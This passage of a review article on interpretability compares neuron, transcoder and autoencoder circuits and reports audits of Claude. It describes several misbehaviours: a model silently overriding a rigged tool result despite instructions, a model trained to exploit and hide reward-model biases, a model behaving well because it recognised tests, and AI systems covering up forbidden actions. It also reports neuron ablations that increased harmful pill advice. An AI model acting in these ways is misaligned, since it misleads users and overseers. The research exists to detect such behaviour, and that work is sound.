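Arora and colleagues looked for edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allows up to 500,000 edges per example. They scored each edge by multiplying the later neuron's score by the share of its value that comes from the earlier neuron. For example, if the earlier neuron supplies 20% of the later neuron's value and the later neuron adds 0.5 to the metric, the edge scores 0.1.

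They then kept the strongest edges and dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing ones. Counting only direct influence, and ignoring paths through other MLP blocks, worked best. This gave more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, fewer than integrated gradients needed.

That is still an average of about 100 outgoing edges per neuron, if all 1,000 neurons remain. Like the earlier faithfulness tests, this one ablated only nodes, so it could not detect a wrong edge between two nodes.

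### The Dallas circuit in neurons

To see whether neuron circuits can also be informative, Arora and colleagues looked for a counterpart to the Dallas–Texas–Austin graph that Lindsey and colleagues had made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 50 questions asking for the capital of the state containing a given city, and traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered them. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, and excluded 12 neurons by hand.

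For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers read the neurons' descriptions, picked 23 that seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the earlier graph, though the model and the units are different.

Some labels fit better than others. The descriptions of all four "say a capital" neurons include the word "capital". But one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

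The researchers then multiplied the neurons in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Rescaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, usually in the way its label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

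### The limits of the comparison

The measurements showing that neurons match latents come from four simple sentence types, all testing subject-verb agreement. The Dallas study and the other case studies show that neuron circuits can be informative on other tasks, but they don't compare the circuits' size and faithfulness with those of latent circuits. A model might use a few dedicated neurons for something as common as grammatical number and still spread rarer features over many neurons.

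The result also depends on the choice of autoencoders. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope are general-purpose dictionaries, and newer or better-tuned ones might give smaller circuits. But the comparison favoured the autoencoders in one respect, because their circuits could include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't have.

Neuron circuits also leave out attention. Arora and colleagues tested these circuits by ablating the neurons outside them and leaving the attention heads running, so near-perfect faithfulness does not mean that 200 neurons explain the whole computation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace why a head attends to a particular token, also without training a dictionary. Automatic descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals they found in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

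Even a circuit of only 200 neurons is large for a person to interpret, which Arora and colleagues name as their main limitation. They interpreted 23 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit. Steering those neurons shows that they matter but doesn't show that they would be enough on their own.

Interpreting the neurons also required descriptions from earlier work, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and automated scoring picked the best. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so describing all of them this way takes more than nine million candidates. This reduces the savings from using neurons but doesn't eliminate them, because latents need descriptions too.

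### Grouping and labelling the neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the steps that had required human judgement. For every neuron in a circuit, the software computes how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token.

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the tokens on which it is most active, but these tokens can be uninformative. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. The two lists can capture influences from much further away.

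Neurons with similar lists go into the same group. To measure similarity, the software compares the input lists and the output lists separately, replaces negative similarities with zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their ordinary mean is 0.5 but their harmonic mean is 0.18. The harmonic mean helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions.

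Language models then write descriptions of each group and score them, as in automated interpretability. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. For inputs, the average score was 0.774 for the model's descriptions and 0.779 for the expert's. For outputs, the averages were 0.812 and 0.648. However, the model's result was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score, so the comparison doesn't show that a single automatic description is as good as an expert's.

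Running the whole pipeline on the capitals questions gave 64 groups. Most of them hardly affected the answer to the Dallas question when set to zero one at a time. But setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas", and doing the same to one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking leftover pills. They traced circuits for many variations of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. On the original prompt, 28% of the answers were harmful. Setting the activations of a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of a group triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised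 the harmful share to 90%.

A person still has to choose the number of groups. The labels describe a group's role only in the prompts studied, and the same neurons may do something else in other text.

### What transcoders find beyond neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests whether training a transcoder finds units that neurons do not provide. It examines 13 public transcoders and counts a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of that neuron. Such copies are rare in the early layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they account for 58% to 83% of latent activity, and the share is higher in larger models.

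The copies also seem to be the part of the transcoder that best reflects how the block works. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real block's. The copies alone gave the same figure, while the other latents alone gave about 0.05. In most of the TopK transcoders trained for the study, more than half of the latents that reappeared after retraining from a different random start were copies of neurons.

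But the study also found that neurons do some things poorly. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings. Transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for "red". The study leaves open how far the model itself represents such units.

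Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations, but noticeably harder at more ordinary levels. A circuit made of a few very active neurons may therefore be interpretable even if most of what those neurons do is not.

Neurons also needed some training to replace the block well. Keeping only the most active neurons and zeroing the rest damaged the model's predictions more than using a transcoder did. The researchers then trained one matrix, far smaller than a dictionary, to correct the output. With this correction, the neurons damaged the predictions less than the transcoders did, but they still reconstructed the output less accurately.

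### Locating known variables

In a different kind of test, researchers choose a variable that the model probably computes and look for the units that carry it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, includes several such tests. In one, the variable is the country a city belongs to. The researchers run the model on a prompt about Paris, but replace the values of the units thought to carry this variable with their values from a prompt about another city. If these are the right units, the model should change its answer about the country but not its answers about the continent or the language.

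The table compares several kinds of unit by how often the model gave the expected answer, averaged over layers. The simplest method replaces the whole activation. Distributed alignment search is a supervised method that learns new directions, training them so that the model gives the expected answers. Plain coordinates and autoencoder latents are fixed in advance, and training only selects which ones to use.

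| Variable | Model | Supervised directions | Coordinates | Latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Position of the right answer in a quiz | Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Carrying a one in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

In these four tests, latents generally did no better than coordinates of the residual stream, and sometimes did clearly worse. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but they are not MLP neurons, so the result is evidence against the autoencoders without showing that MLP neurons are good units.

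The supervised directions did better than the coordinates in most tests, which suggests that the variables often lie along directions that don't match any single coordinate. A dictionary could contain those directions, but the public dictionaries evidently didn't capture them well enough. The result is also compatible with the finding that latents give smaller circuits than coordinates, because this score measures whether the intervention works, not how many units it changes.

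In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, an academic workshop, invited researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part about variables. The team's two methods added nonlinear functions to the supervised search and raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can construct a variable that the model does not use.

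Three teams entered the other part, on finding circuits, and none of them used a method based on autoencoders. Averaging the scores of several attribution methods helped, as did dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data.

### The case against superposition

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) went further and argued that neurons in modern models are good units in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts.

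Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme values, roughly the top and bottom 3%. This supports the practice of building circuits from strongly active neurons. But in a layer with 14,336 neurons, like those of Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining 7.8% would be about 1,100 neurons, while many of the dictionaries described earlier have fewer than 100 latents active on a token. A small increase in average loss can also hide damage to rare abilities.

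Tigges and colleagues also examined what each neuron does in different contexts by tracing which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model given a description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

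Random text is an easy comparison because almost any passage about tornadoes looks different from it. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, concludes more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The earlier interpretation was that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination of those dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this.

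The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network is given modern architectural improvements but keeps the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for general concepts, such as cars of every kind, while larger ones had neurons for particular types of car. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict that in a network with too few neurons, a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts.

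The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay explains many apparently unrelated responses as the result of gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

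Cammarata calls this conclusion a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. The "diy" example shows that the latter is a matter of judgement. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated, and with enough intermediate steps one could connect almost any two concepts.

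A network with readable neurons can still use superposition for some features. Possible examples include the two-word phrases that transcoder latents detected but neurons did not, and the three neurons that together represented "red". Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their results and the Qwen audits weaken the assumption that neurons are unusable, but they do not show that every feature a model uses has its own neuron.

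### Training the model to be sparse

Another option is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. Bricken and colleagues had given up on doing this by making the neurons monosemantic. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections instead. Only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in their sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

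In one study, researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping gradually fewer weights as training went on. They then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

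One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP block uses one neuron to detect any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

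Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to recognise a nested list if it was long enough. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

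Weight-sparse models need no dictionary, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones. The circuits they explained in detail were ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, some nodes still had several meanings.

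One way to explain an existing model is to train a sparse model alongside it, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one experiment, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carrying the change across a bridge made the existing model much more likely to produce the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from a four-layer model. The bridges are also a form of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so this method brings back the problem of imperfect translation.

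Parameter decomposition works on an existing model's weights instead of its activations. It writes them as a sum,

$$W\approx\sum_c W_c ,$$

and looks for simple components $W_c$ of which only a few matter for any one input. Gao and colleagues cite two versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, both from 2025. A component can include the weights that read a signal as well as those that write the result. In the earlier example of ten neurons that jointly compute $x^2$, one component could in principle hold the whole calculation, whereas an autoencoder would see only the neurons' values. But finding the components takes an optimisation of its own, so this approach also replaces the training of a dictionary with a different kind of training.

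## What the resulting circuits have been useful for

Training dictionaries is easier to justify if the resulting circuits let people do something they couldn't do more easily another way. The strongest example so far is SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced with their method for finding circuits. A person examines the latents in a classifier's circuit and switches off those unrelated to the task.

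### Removing gender from a classifier

SHIFT is meant for classifiers that may have learned the wrong thing because two properties always went together in the training data. Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. In their training set every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier that detected only gender would get every example right. They then applied SHIFT in four steps:

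1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy, using zero as the patch value. It contained 67 latents.
2. Read the texts that activate each latent most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote feminine words in biographies of women.
3. Ablate those 55 latents.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same one-sided data to restore some of its accuracy.

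They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this balanced set, a classifier that ignored gender would match the gender labels about half the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
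| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 coordinates, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 latents, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns also imply each classifier's accuracy on male nurses and female professors, for whom gender points to the wrong profession. Every prediction for these people matches exactly one of the two labels, while a prediction for anyone else matches both or neither. The original classifier's two scores add up to 149.3, so it was right about 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 24.5% of the male nurses and female professors. SHIFT raised the latter accuracy to about 85%, and further training raised it to about 91%.

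The concept bottleneck is the fairest comparison, because it also works without balanced data. Its classifier uses only the similarity between an activation and each of a list of concept vectors. The methods marked "chosen with balanced data" had an advantage over SHIFT, since Marks and colleagues used the gender labels to pick what to ablate. SHIFT, for which they picked latents by interpreting them, did just as well on profession and better on the worst group.

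They had also planned to try SHIFT by hand on "neurons" (again single coordinates, not MLP neurons), but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether SHIFT would work with MLP neurons and the automatic descriptions now available for them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the circuit's edges. SHIFT needs a list of latents that affect the classifier and a label for each, but a person can carry out all four steps without knowing how the latents influence one another.

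A later criticism is that the task was too easy. Tim Hua's 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* found that deleting gendered words also does well on it. This works because the words that reveal gender are easy to list. Marks and colleagues had a harder problem in mind, in which a model learns to win its overseer's approval instead of behaving well, and either behavior would explain the training rewards equally well. No list of words would separate the two, and the biography task doesn't test whether SHIFT would help.

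Scores on this kind of task can also be misleading, because even a dictionary of the exact true features did not get the best score in the earlier benchmark audit.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

In 2025 several groups tested whether latents beat simpler tools on practical tasks, and mostly found that they did not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a classifier based on a few interpretable latents to rely on the concept of harmful intent itself, and so to keep working on kinds of prompt missing from its training data.

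The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each coordinate of the activation. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

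In another test, a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Some of the information about harmful intent was evidently in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They focused on conditions in which a sparse, interpretable classifier might have an advantage: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard classifiers and then from the same set with latent-based classifiers added. Adding the latent-based classifiers gave no consistent improvement.

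The researchers also looked for uses beyond classification. Latents helped reveal spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers put serious effort into a baseline. They add that they had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines.

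Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers express some concept. The main comparison for steering is AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and a low rating on any of them pulled down the overall score. On two Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best method that learned a single direction from labelled examples and 0.17 for autoencoder latents.

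AxBench chose each latent by its label, which usually describes the text that activates the latent rather than its effect on the output. Other latents might therefore steer the model better. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. If so, the connections in a circuit could help researchers choose latents for steering.

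### How far these results bear on circuits

These three studies tested whether one latent or a small set of latents could detect or produce a concept chosen in advance, and none of them built a circuit. MIB, which looked for variables inside the model, also tested latents as representations of known concepts.

A dictionary could fail such classification tests and still be good for finding circuits. People find "harmful intent" a useful category, but the model may arrive at a refusal through several narrower steps that no single latent summarises. Even a perfect dictionary may not beat a linear probe at classification, because training fits all of the probe's weights to that task.

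But some of the results matter for circuits. If the reconstruction loses information about harmful intent, a circuit for refusing harmful requests will have some of that information in its error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Labels may also mislead anyone who uses them to interpret a circuit, because some latents steer poorly towards the concept in their label.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that the tests use them for the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone must already have thought of the concept and collected data that isolate it. An autoencoder needs neither, so they consider it better suited to finding what a model represents when nobody knows what to look for. SHIFT supports their argument, because its users had no labels that separated gender from profession.

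This reply explains why losing to a probe is not decisive, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are the best tool for exploration. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues on spurious correlations are evidence against that. Baselines also keep improving. When a simple method matches an autoencoder, the task was often easier than it looked, and success on it is weaker evidence for any interpretability method. A simple method could still match SHIFT on harder tasks if someone finds an equivalent of deleting the gendered words.

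### Auditing Claude

Anthropic has used circuits to investigate odd behaviour in its own models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report tool results accurately.

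An attribution graph helped to explain why the model gave its own answer instead of the tool's. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem, so it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. When it wrote its reply, it used both answers, and the latent for "ends in 91" outweighed the one for "ends in 92". A probe for dishonesty would not have explained how this happened.

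The graph came second in that investigation. The auditors first got the idea from a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and the other, cut off at the layer under study, turns the text back into an activation. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and $z$ the text, training minimises the average of

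$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-\text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z\sim\text{AV}(\mathbf{h}),$$

where AV is the model that writes the text and AR the one that reads it. The text takes the place of the list of active latents. AR learns by ordinary regression. No gradient can pass through the choice of words, so AV learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction.

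This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and added a penalty that keeps AV from moving too far from its starting point. The finished versions explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

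These descriptions helped auditors find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The auditors therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

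### A contest between the two kinds of autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the tools on a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide this. For example, one supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes.

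In one test, an AI agent had to find the root cause of a model's quirks, which was that the model had learned about certain biases and was exploiting them. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

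In an earlier experiment of this kind, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder was little more than a complicated way to search the training data. In their own test, an agent that could search the data from the first stage of training usually found the invented documents almost immediately.

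The comparison was somewhat uneven because, although neither autoencoder saw the invented documents during its own training, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of a model that had. Its results also depended on the layer, since versions trained on a later layer described particular biases but did not mention reward models. The agents used single latents, so the test does not show whether attribution graphs would have helped.

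Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute to train and use. For one layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 GPU-hours. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only one pass through its encoder for each activation.

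The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was processing, though most of these claims are related to the text's subject. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than those that don't. A description can also include information that isn't in the activation, because the network that writes it is a full language model and can make inferences of its own.

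The main limitation of natural language autoencoders for studying circuits is that they describe one activation at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say these autoencoders cannot yet show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses. In the rigged tool case, the autoencoder quickly produced a possible explanation, which researchers then tested with the attribution graph.

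### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set aside basic research on sparse autoencoders after the harmful-intent results and similar work. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it also no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now works on problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI, using whatever method works.

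Nanda and colleagues give sparse autoencoders as one of their main examples of what went wrong in their research. They spent much of 2024 on designs that gave better reconstructions at a given sparsity, without knowing what a better score would allow anyone to do. They say they learned much more from practical tasks, where their predictions about classifiers were mostly wrong and their attempts to remove knowledge from a model also went badly. They now choose a measurable task first, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and linear probes, and use more complex ones only when those fail.

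They cite an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of this approach. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue that simple steering can achieve more than complex methods.

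Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for making unexpected discoveries, and they don't say that the ambitious programme is impossible or that others should stop pursuing it. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later the same month. One reader objected to the new approach, arguing that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will be useful are unlikely to make fundamental discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

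Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, the approach behind attribution graphs. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

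Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with the old methods. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. The answer often depends on what the model was representing when it acted.

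These decisions reflect what each laboratory considers most useful now. DeepMind based its decision partly on evidence against autoencoders, which is worth taking seriously for the tasks it covers. But neither announcement includes a test of whether circuits made of latents are correct.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 introduced the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. In October, Anthropic described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which needs no dictionary to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to produce one linear map per layer. The new version groups similar activations, computes an average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than earlier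 versions did.
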